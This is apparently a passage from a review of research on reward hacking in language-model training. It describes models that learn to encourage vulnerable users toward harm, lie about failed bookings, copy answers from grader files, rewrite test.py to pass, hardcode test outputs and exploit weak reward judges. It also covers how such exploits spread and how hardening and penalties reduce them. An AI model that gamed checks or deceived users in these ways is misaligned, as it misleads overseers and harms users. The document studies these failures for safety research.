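An exploit may also work in only some cases. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how few such cases may be enough for a model to learn it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Some users rewarded encouragement to give in, and the rest preferred sound advice.

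When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model still learned to encourage them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. Encouraging every user would have lowered the average reward, but each conversation included a description of the user, and the model learned to tell the two groups apart. The descriptions originally implied that the vulnerable users were gullible, but Williams and colleagues got the same result without that hint. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original model, so a test that averages over ordinary prompts could miss the behaviour.

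They also tried using another language model to find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. In a travel-booking task, this stopped the model from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, much as Lyu and colleagues' policy moved to another pattern after its first was blocked. These experiments all used simulated users, whose ratings may be easier to game than those of real people.

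Later experiments varied how much of the training data contained a loophole. Wang and colleagues leaked answers in only about a quarter of their mathematics problems, and in another run accepted any negative number as correct on half the problems. In both runs, the model learned to use the loophole where it existed. Each loophole worked on a whole category of problems, so the model could use the same trick many times.

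Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a very different result for errors that work on only one problem. They trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The grader always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Sometimes each problem had its own wrong answer, and sometimes several or all of the problems shared one.

At the start, about 13% of the network's accepted answers were wrong. Training with GRPO lowered this figure by 10 percentage points when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and raised it by 66 points when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. The figure stayed the same when about 27% of the problems accepted the same wrong answer. Because the problems share parameters, accepting or rejecting a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more or less likely on all of them. When Li and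 colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the network, the change no longer depended on how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

Which errors a developer fixes can therefore matter more than how many. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the error shared by all problems left the network with 98.7% accuracy, while removing the scattered errors left it with 90.9%. With larger training steps, the gap grew to 38 percentage points. The main finding is limited to smaller steps, because with the largest steps even errors on single problems spread.

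This result may differ from the one for 2% of users because those users had something recognisable in common and the same kind of encouragement worked on all of them, whereas a wrong answer to a single multiplication problem has no such common feature. Williams and colleagues' model was also tens of thousands of times larger, which may have helped it behave differently with different users.

Zhang (2026, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*) studied reward errors that nobody had planted. A widely used set of short programming tasks has about three tests per task, which some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of these tasks, using either the original tests or a stricter set with about 105 tests per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

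The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. About half of the accepted failures contained real bugs, so the inflation was not just an artifact of the stricter tests. But on new tasks, models trained with the original tests did only 0.2 points worse than those trained with the stricter ones. The rate of accepted wrong programs reached its long-run level within the first few steps and did not grow, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. At least in small models over short runs, the environment rewarded mistakes but did not teach the models to make more of them.

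Li and colleagues suggest that their result may explain why. The weak tests accept a different wrong program on each task, but editing the test file in Countdown works on every puzzle. Nobody has measured how widely tasks share errors in either setting, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Hardening the environment for a finished model

Developers can also make an environment harder to exploit after training has ended. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on long tasks with files, a command line and a Python interpreter. One task required the model to search a large log for certain records. A neighbouring folder, meant only for the grader, contained a file with the answers. OpenAI's o3 found the file and copied the answers in two steps, while an honest search took about eight.

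Thaman then hardened the environment by restricting access to files, protecting the grading code and checking intermediate steps, among other changes. When o3 could no longer access the folder, it did the search honestly. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts, while the task success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

The models' parameters were the same in both environments, so the exploit rate fell because the models had fewer opportunities to exploit, not because they had learned something different. A model cannot copy answers from a missing file, but if the file were restored, the exploit rate would presumably return to its earlier level at once. Hardening an environment during training also removes the rewards that would have made the exploit more common. It could therefore reduce exploiting in later, unhardened environments, which Thaman's experiment could not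 test.

Exploit rates also depended on how much honest work a task required. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with larger files, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the available exploits unchanged. All 13 models exploited more often on these versions. The rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Hard problems also encouraged exploits in Lyu and colleagues' training runs, but there the reason was that they increased the advantage of an accepted exploit. Thaman's models received no reward during the test, so difficulty could affect only their choices while working.

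## Why are equally rewarded exploits learned at different speeds?

A model can learn equally rewarded exploits at very different speeds. Training only reinforces what the policy already produces, so a rare exploit starts slowly. The speed also depends on how much reward the policy can earn by doing the task honestly. In one set of experiments with a fixed bonus, the model took between 11 and more than 100 training steps to use an exploit half of the time. That range is far wider than the shift in onset Wang and colleagues found when they more than tripled a bonus. An experiment that varies the reward can therefore mislead if the exploit's starting rate or the task's difficulty also varies.

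### Six words with the same bonus

The widest range of speeds comes from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, with a reward in two parts:

reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × hidden score

The visible score measured how well the model did the task in the prompt. The hidden score, which the prompt never mentioned, was 1 if the response contained a chosen word and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

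| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The model produced 128 responses per step. At the start of training, about ten would contain "forgotten", while "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps.

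Rarity slowed learning less than plain policy gradient predicts. According to the time-to-takeover formula, "copper" should have taken about 20 times as long as "forgotten", but it took only four times as long. The optimizer, Adam, may explain part of the difference because it enlarges small gradients. If Adam moved the logit at a constant speed, "copper" would have taken 2.3 times as long.

The figures for the rarest words are imprecise. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which suggests that the researchers saw "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. Such small counts are not enough to rank the three words. The words also differed in how well they suited the task. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, for instance as a copper key. The model changed the kind of story it wrote to fit in "Tuesday", which made "iron" 20 percentage points more common.

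Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays an exploit but never prevents it. In practice, a run may end before a rare exploit appears. At 128 responses per step, a model would produce a one-in-a-million exploit about once every 7,800 steps.

### Competition from the visible task

In another experiment, the researchers always rewarded the word "silver" and varied the visible task. The model had to write about subjects like exercise and follow up to nine rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences.

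| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules had to be met at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one rule was enough | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

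The hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was too hard for the model and slowest when the model could gradually improve at it. Prime Intellect attributes this to competing gradients. The update from each response depends mostly on whether it scored above or below its group's average, and the visible score decides most of these comparisons when it varies within a group. If every response gets the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, only the hidden word separates them, so the whole update reinforces the word.

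This account fits some algorithms better than others. Under plain policy gradient, the updates for the two scores add up, so progress on the visible task doesn't slow learning of the word. Under GRPO, the two scores compete because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the word's advantage shrinks when other responses in the group gain reward from the visible task.

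A difference in rewards can explain why the results for easy tasks differ from those of Lyu and colleagues, whose policy learned exploits only on hard problems. In their runs, an exploit earned only as much as a correct answer. The hidden word earned its reward on top of the visible score, so even when every response passed, a response with the word still scored higher than one without it.

When the researchers banned words containing the letter "v", the model took up the exploit word "silver" even more readily, although using it broke the rule. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so the ban was hard to satisfy and the visible score soon stopped rising. After that, the hidden word was the main remaining source of reward.

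The ranking in the table is less certain than the broad contrast, because the researchers report no repeated runs. The two runs with gradually rising scores were 19 steps apart, while only 7 steps separated the faster of them from a run with a perfect visible score. Prime Intellect also has a commercial interest in the work, since it sells reinforcement learning as a hosted service (*Introducing Lab*, 2026) and the post about hidden words offers free credits for further experiments on its platform. But the company released the environment, so others can check the results.

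### A ban that sped up the exploit

Wording in the training prompt can also change how quickly a model learns an exploit. Prime Intellect repeated the "silver" experiment with an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours. The word then took over at step 41 instead of step 64. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it took over at step 53 instead of step 66. Telling the models they could optimise for any scoring pattern had inconsistent effects. The word took over earlier in the smaller model, at step 51, but the larger model did not take up the word within 100 steps.

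The researchers suspect that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely and that such small models handle "do not" poorly. If so, the ban worked by raising the exploit's starting rate rather than by changing the model's goal. Measuring how often "silver" appeared under each prompt before training would test this.

Khalifa and colleagues saw the opposite effect in Countdown, where their prompts named the exploit. Telling the model not to modify test.py suppressed cheating quickly, but it also made the model worse at solving puzzles honestly. The share of puzzles it really solved fell to zero with the stricter of two wordings and settled near 40% with the milder one.

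### A small share of cheating examples

Countdown also shows how much a model's earlier training matters. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned models on solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, a common way to prepare small models, and repeated the reinforcement learning. They kept all 15,599 solutions that passed test.py. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats that o4-mini had produced unprompted when it could not find an answer.

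This small share was enough to make cheating by Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peak at 80–90% of responses during training. But Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B but kept the reward the same, its cheating stayed near zero throughout, and it learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

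To separate the share of cheating examples from the amount of data, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three models on exactly 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating began later with 5% than with the higher shares in all three. The final rates followed different patterns:

| Model | Final cheating rate with 5% cheats | With 10% or 20% cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80% |
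| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |

In Llama, the starting rate affected when cheating began but not how much the model cheated by the end, as plain policy gradient predicts. In the two Qwen models, the final rates still differed. Perhaps the models with fewer cheating examples learned to solve the puzzles first, so cheating would have added little reward.

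Both honest practice and examples of cheating seem to matter. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after direct reinforcement learning, but 19% of the time when the researchers first fine-tuned it on data that was 95% honest. Llama-3.2-3B cheated far less after training on 190 cheats among 15,599 examples than after training on 100 among 2,000. The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number, although the larger set also gave the model much more practice at solving puzzles.

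The starting point may also influence which exploit a model learns. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always made test.py return True, while Qwen2.5-3B, trained directly, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

Cheating learned in Countdown spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the share of exploits among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On harder problems from LeetCode, the shares after training were 14% and 10%. The models cheated differently there, writing programs that hardcoded the answers the visible tests expected. A model's starting propensity to cheat in one environment can therefore depend on what it learned in another.

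Khalifa and colleagues also tested penalties that reduce the reward for cheating. Even the smallest penalty, which left a cheat worth 0.75, brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it further. The smallest penalty's success may depend on the models' skill, because a model that can solve 78% of the puzzles earns slightly more on average from honest work than from cheating. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating elsewhere, to 15% on HumanEval and 3% on LeetCode.

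Inoculation prompting, which adds text about the loophole to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards, had less lasting success. The models cheated almost every time with the text present and hardly ever once it was removed, but the method reduced honest performance somewhat during training.

### Models that can cheat but seldom do

A model may be able to use an exploit but do so too rarely for training to reinforce it. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports this problem in Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, trained on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem's description hinted at a flaw planted in its checker. Across many versions of reinforcement learning, the models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Some of the few apparent exploits were genuine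 attempts at a solution whose bugs the flawed checker missed.

To find out why, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Since the two models were equally able to exploit the checkers, EleutherAI suggests that Qwen learned slowly in reinforcement learning because it exploited them less readily. However, EleutherAI did not run the same reinforcement learning on GPT-OSS.

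In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, two other models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, reliably learned to cheat without such encouragement during reinforcement learning on a large, varied collection of exploitable coding environments.

A later EleutherAI model, *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, shows that Qwen can learn exploits quickly from a different starting point. Its developers trained Qwen3-8B on about 70,000 documents about reward hacking and nearly 3,000 about the flaws in their own checkers. This raised the exploit rate from 0.9% to 2.1% when the prompt asked for exploits. GRPO then produced near-total exploitation within tens of steps on problem sets rich in the three kinds of exploit that the model already tended to use. Exploitation did not rise sharply on sets where those exploits were scarce.

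The extra training also cut the share of problems the model solved honestly from 15.3% to 7.9%. This drop and the higher exploit rate both favour the exploit, so the faster learning cannot be attributed to the higher exploit rate alone.

### Simulating a run before training

If onset depends on so many factors, how often a policy exploits before training may not be enough to predict it. Deng and colleagues confirmed this with coding problems on which an exploit always earned as much as a correct program. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are exploits. One policy exploited more often than another before training but reached onset later. This is compatible with the success of exposure as a predictor in Lyu and colleagues' work, because they compared exploits competing within the same run, with the same policy, problems and training settings.

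Their simulator, SimHack, predicts onset without training the model in question. Deng and colleagues first sample many responses from the untrained model to estimate its chances of producing a correct answer, an exploit or anything else on each problem. At each step, the simulator draws random outcomes for the scheduled problems, then adjusts the chances on all the problems according to which outcomes scored above their group's average. An exploit that earns reward on one problem can thus make exploits more likely on another. Deng and colleagues estimate the strength of these effects from a few real training runs.

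In the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and predicted eight training recipes for a model with 4 billion. They simulated each recipe 100 times and compared the result with real runs:

| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

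SimHack did better than five real runs partly because five runs give a noisy estimate. For one recipe, both methods had zero error, probably because no run reached onset before training ended. Leaving out that recipe raises the average error to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five runs, so SimHack still does better. SimHack also saves computation when there are many recipes to compare, because its ten small runs took about 133 hours of processor time in total, while one real run of the larger model takes about 49 hours.

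Changing the training recipe can shift the onset of an exploit even when the reward stays fixed. Generating more responses to each problem brought onset forward, presumably because the policy found the exploit sooner. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems then come together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit. They used the simulator to pick four problem orders that looked safer. In real training, these orders delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders, and the models wrote slightly more correct programs before onset.

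SimHack needs real runs in the same environment on problems from the same pool. It also needs a program that can recognise the exploit, so it can help a developer choose between recipes only when the loophole is already known.

### What a test of the payoff must hold fixed

A null result from a reward experiment may mean only that the policy rarely or never produced the exploit. In one control run by Lyu and colleagues, the policy produced 5 of the empty answers they were looking for in 76,800 responses, and no exploit took hold. If they had repeated that run with larger rewards, the exploit rate would probably have stayed flat, but that would not have shown whether reward size matters.

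Testing a model before training can miss exploits that it rarely uses. In a study of early warning signs, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on some kinds of exploit and tested it for other kinds as training progressed. The first test found only two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. Four kinds did not appear until the model had trained for about 25 steps, yet the model eventually used them in 44% of attempts. If an exploit never appears in 10,000 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, a run with 76,800 responses would contain about 23 exploits.

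The researchers estimated such low rates by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards cheating and correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, their estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low. One reason was that most early exploits looked accidental. In a test soon after training began, 62.5% of the exploits came from reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so a search for deliberate cheating would have missed most of the behaviour that reinforcement learning could reward.

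Experimenters should therefore count exploits before and during training, and record how many earned reward. If a larger reward has no effect but the policy never produced the exploit, the experiment has not tested the reward. The result is informative if the policy was rewarded for the exploit hundreds of times and the algorithm preserves differences in reward size.

When an exploit is too rare to study, experimenters can add examples of it to the fine-tuning data, as Lyu and colleagues did. The added examples can also change how well the model does honest work, so training at every reward level should start from the same fine-tuned model and use the same problems, in the same order, with the same number of responses to each. Experimenters should also track the rate of honest success, since the exploit premium depends on it.

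Each reward level also needs several runs, and even five may be too few. For one problem order that Deng and colleagues tested, the median onset of five runs differed from the median of five other runs by 45% on average.

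## What happens when a reward model is optimized against more strongly?

When training pushes a policy harder towards high scores from a reward model, its responses usually get better at first and then worse, while the scores keep rising. Researchers call the decline overoptimization. It was first measured carefully in 2022 and still appears in models trained in 2026. Overoptimization alone doesn't show that failures follow incentives, because stronger optimization doesn't change the reward for any particular exploit, and responses can get worse even if the policy has learned no exploit. It is evidence about incentives only if experimenters also measure how often the policy uses a known exploit.

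### Why a reward model has errors to exploit

Training on people's comparisons adjusts a reward model until the difference between two responses' scores predicts which one a person would prefer:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 points higher than B, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%.

The comparisons cover a tiny share of all possible responses, so the reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give answer length as an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If people preferred the longer answer in every comparison, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers even beyond the length people want.

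Optimization tends to find such errors because it selects high-scoring responses. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and stricter selection can favour the overrated ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) therefore argues that a reward model's accuracy on the best responses matters more than its average accuracy.

### A large reward model in place of people

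Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take many judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

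They applied optimization pressure in two ways, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, they sampled n responses to a prompt from the policy and kept the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, and the pressure grows with n. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning, which they ran mostly without a KL penalty, the pressure grows as training continues.

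One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 attempts, the response with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, it was a description of a tornado full of debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a passable answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic like this, but the average over many prompts followed a smooth curve.

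### The two formulas and their peaks

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the starting policy have a true reward of zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

Here *a* describes the gain from optimization and *b* how quickly overoptimization erodes it. Both depend on the method and the proxy.

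The true reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is *a* − 2*b* *d*, so the peak is at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the true reward is *a*²/(4*b*). For reinforcement learning the slope is *a* − *b* log *d* − *b*, so the peak is at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1), where the true reward is *b* times *d*. The table gives these values for an invented case in which *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4 for both methods.

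| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| *d* at the peak | 1.25 | 4.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 1.6 | 20.1 |
| True reward at the peak | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| KL divergence at which the gain is gone | 6.3 | 148 |

Best-of-n would reach its peak gain at about 12 responses and lose all of it by about 1,400. The decline is gentler in reinforcement learning. For any values of *a* and *b*, doubling *d* from its value at the peak leaves 61% of the peak gain in reinforcement learning and none in best-of-n.

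Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Larger proxies, more data and a KL penalty

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. In reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for every proxy, but *b* fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the peak was higher and came later. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

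Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not overoptimize more, though they tried only two sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

At a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like stopping the run early, in that the policy followed the same gold-score curve but didn't get as far along it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

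KL divergence is also a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can also move a long way from its starting point without changing either score. The two methods looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

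### The same shape without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), train the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

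Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak restraints on divergence, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but a quadratic curve in *d*, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The exact shape of the curve is therefore uncertain, although the rise and fall is well supported.

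The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, and the largest overoptimized least. In direct alignment, the same network acts as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are more robust. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that policy size hardly matters.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that very different policies can fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose one person prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. Under DPO, a policy that always writes C fits these data as well as one that splits its responses between A and B, even if C is terrible.

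### How much pressure the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, distinguish how far the policy may move (its divergence budget, *K*) from how many comparisons the proxy was trained on (*M*). The earlier work had conflated these two limits.

They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of *N* such draws lies about σ√(2 log *N*) above the average. A policy with budget *K* can do roughly as well as choosing the best of e^*K* responses, for a gain of about σ√(2*K*). But *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses and give no information about any others, which limits the gain to about σ√(2 log *M*). The lower limit applies:

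largest gain ≈ σ√(2 × min(*K*, log *M*))

(This leaves out a factor for the share of responses that suit a given prompt.) The useful divergence budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify raising *K* by about 4.6.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 and, for each proxy, recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. When the labels were noisy, log *M* fit slightly better than √log *M*. The returns to data clearly diminish fast, but it is less certain that they follow √log *M* rather than log *M*, at least for the smallest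 proxy.

The law describes the best achievable result, so its curve levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. It shows when further optimization stops helping but not how much harm it does. The experiments also didn't train a policy. They used only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates training with a KL penalty.

### Current models and language-model judges

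Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found that the gold score rose and then fell in reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini graded the responses against a written rubric for each prompt. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as the gold judge and graded answers to a separate set of questions. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Gold scores for models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters also declined after peaking.

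Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by dropping a random part of each rubric from the reward at every step. With about half of the criteria dropped, the average gold score in the last 200 steps rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. They suggest that a template written to satisfy one criterion no longer earns its reward reliably. If so, the method would change the reward an exploit earns, not just the optimization pressure. But they offer this explanation only as an intuition, and they ran each setting once.

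### Why more pressure is not a larger reward

A larger reward for an exploit moves it up the ranking of responses by reward. Stronger optimization doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the policy follow the ranking more closely. If an exploit ranks high but not at the top, stronger optimization can first make it more common and then eliminate it.

For example, suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an exploit, and the proxy gives all of those responses the same score. The table shows how often best-of-n would select one of them.

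| Responses per prompt | Exploit scores above 90% of other responses | Exploit scores above all other responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 63% |

Optimization pressure increases down each column, and the exploit's score increases across each row. In the right-hand column, the exploit rate rises from 1% to 63% while the exploit's score stays the same. An experimenter who varied only the number of responses would see a steep dose-response curve, but it would show the effect of stronger selection rather than of a higher score for the exploit.

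Under a KL penalty with weight β, raising an exploit's reward and lowering β can have the same effect if there is only one exploit and it earns more than honest work. The exploit's final rate then depends only on its extra reward divided by β. But lowering β also magnifies every other difference in score, including those that favour honest work. If honest work earns more than the exploit, lowering β makes the exploit rarer, whereas a large enough bonus for the exploit makes it more common.

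### A fall in true reward without an exploit

Random errors in the proxy also make optimization less effective. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, true reward then rises by half as much as the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues concluded that something else caused most of the decline in their experiments, probably responses unlike those the proxy had learned from.

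Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution, can do more damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with a true reward no better than the starting model's, because the top scores come almost entirely from huge errors. When errors are independent and light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty raises true reward without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) likewise found that the damage depends on how heavy the error's tail is.

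Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, so they suspect that the fall Gao and colleagues saw arose because error and quality were related. The responses a proxy overrates most may have features that the gold model scores low. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows how much this relationship can matter. In one of its examples, errors are heavy-tailed and largest for the worst responses, and optimizing the proxy drives true reward to its minimum. In another, error and quality are correlated but both normally distributed, and true reward keeps rising as long as quality varies more than the error does.

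Even a relationship between error and quality doesn't require an exploit. An example adapted from Kwa and colleagues makes the proxy exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for ordinary ones. True reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy has no error for responses more than 1 from the mean, and for the rest its error averages zero with a standard deviation of 2. Responses with a proxy score above 1 then have an average true reward of 0.74. Those above 3 average only 0.34, because most are ordinary responses with lucky scores. True reward falls as selection gets stricter, although the overrated responses need have no feature in common that a policy could learn. (At still higher scores the average climbs slowly towards 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.)

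Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, so a fall in true reward there cannot be a failure that the policy learned. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that true reward has at most one peak under best-of-n and similar methods, and uses samples of the true reward to find where to stop optimizing. Stopping there can limit the loss of true reward, but a developer can find that point without knowing what is wrong with the responses that the reward model overrates.

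### Counting an identified exploit

To connect overoptimization with incentives, experimenters need to name a behaviour, count how often it occurs at each level of optimization pressure, and measure how much it raises the proxy score. Yang and colleagues did part of this. They argue that a constant bias in either judge would shift a curve but could not make the gold score fall while the proxy score rose. They acknowledge that the gold judge's errors might change as the policy changed, so they also examined the responses. Late in training, the responses were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. These patterns are better evidence of a learned shortcut than the falling gold score alone.

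In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak or a strong training judge and kept the other settings the same. They measured an exploitation rate every 25 steps. To do this, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that three stronger judges all rejected.

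| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions. Training produced more errors, but the mix of errors hardly changed. In the most common kind, about a third of the total, the judge gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one.

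The comparison between judges comes closer to testing the effect of payoffs than the trend over time does, because the weak judge rewards more of the undeserving responses. But the measure is partly circular, since a judge that made no mistakes would have an exploitation rate of zero however the policy behaved. The rate can also rise when genuine improvements become rarer, even if the number of undeserved credits stays the same. A cleaner measure would count a specific behaviour, such as meeting only one of two requirements, in the same way for both policies.

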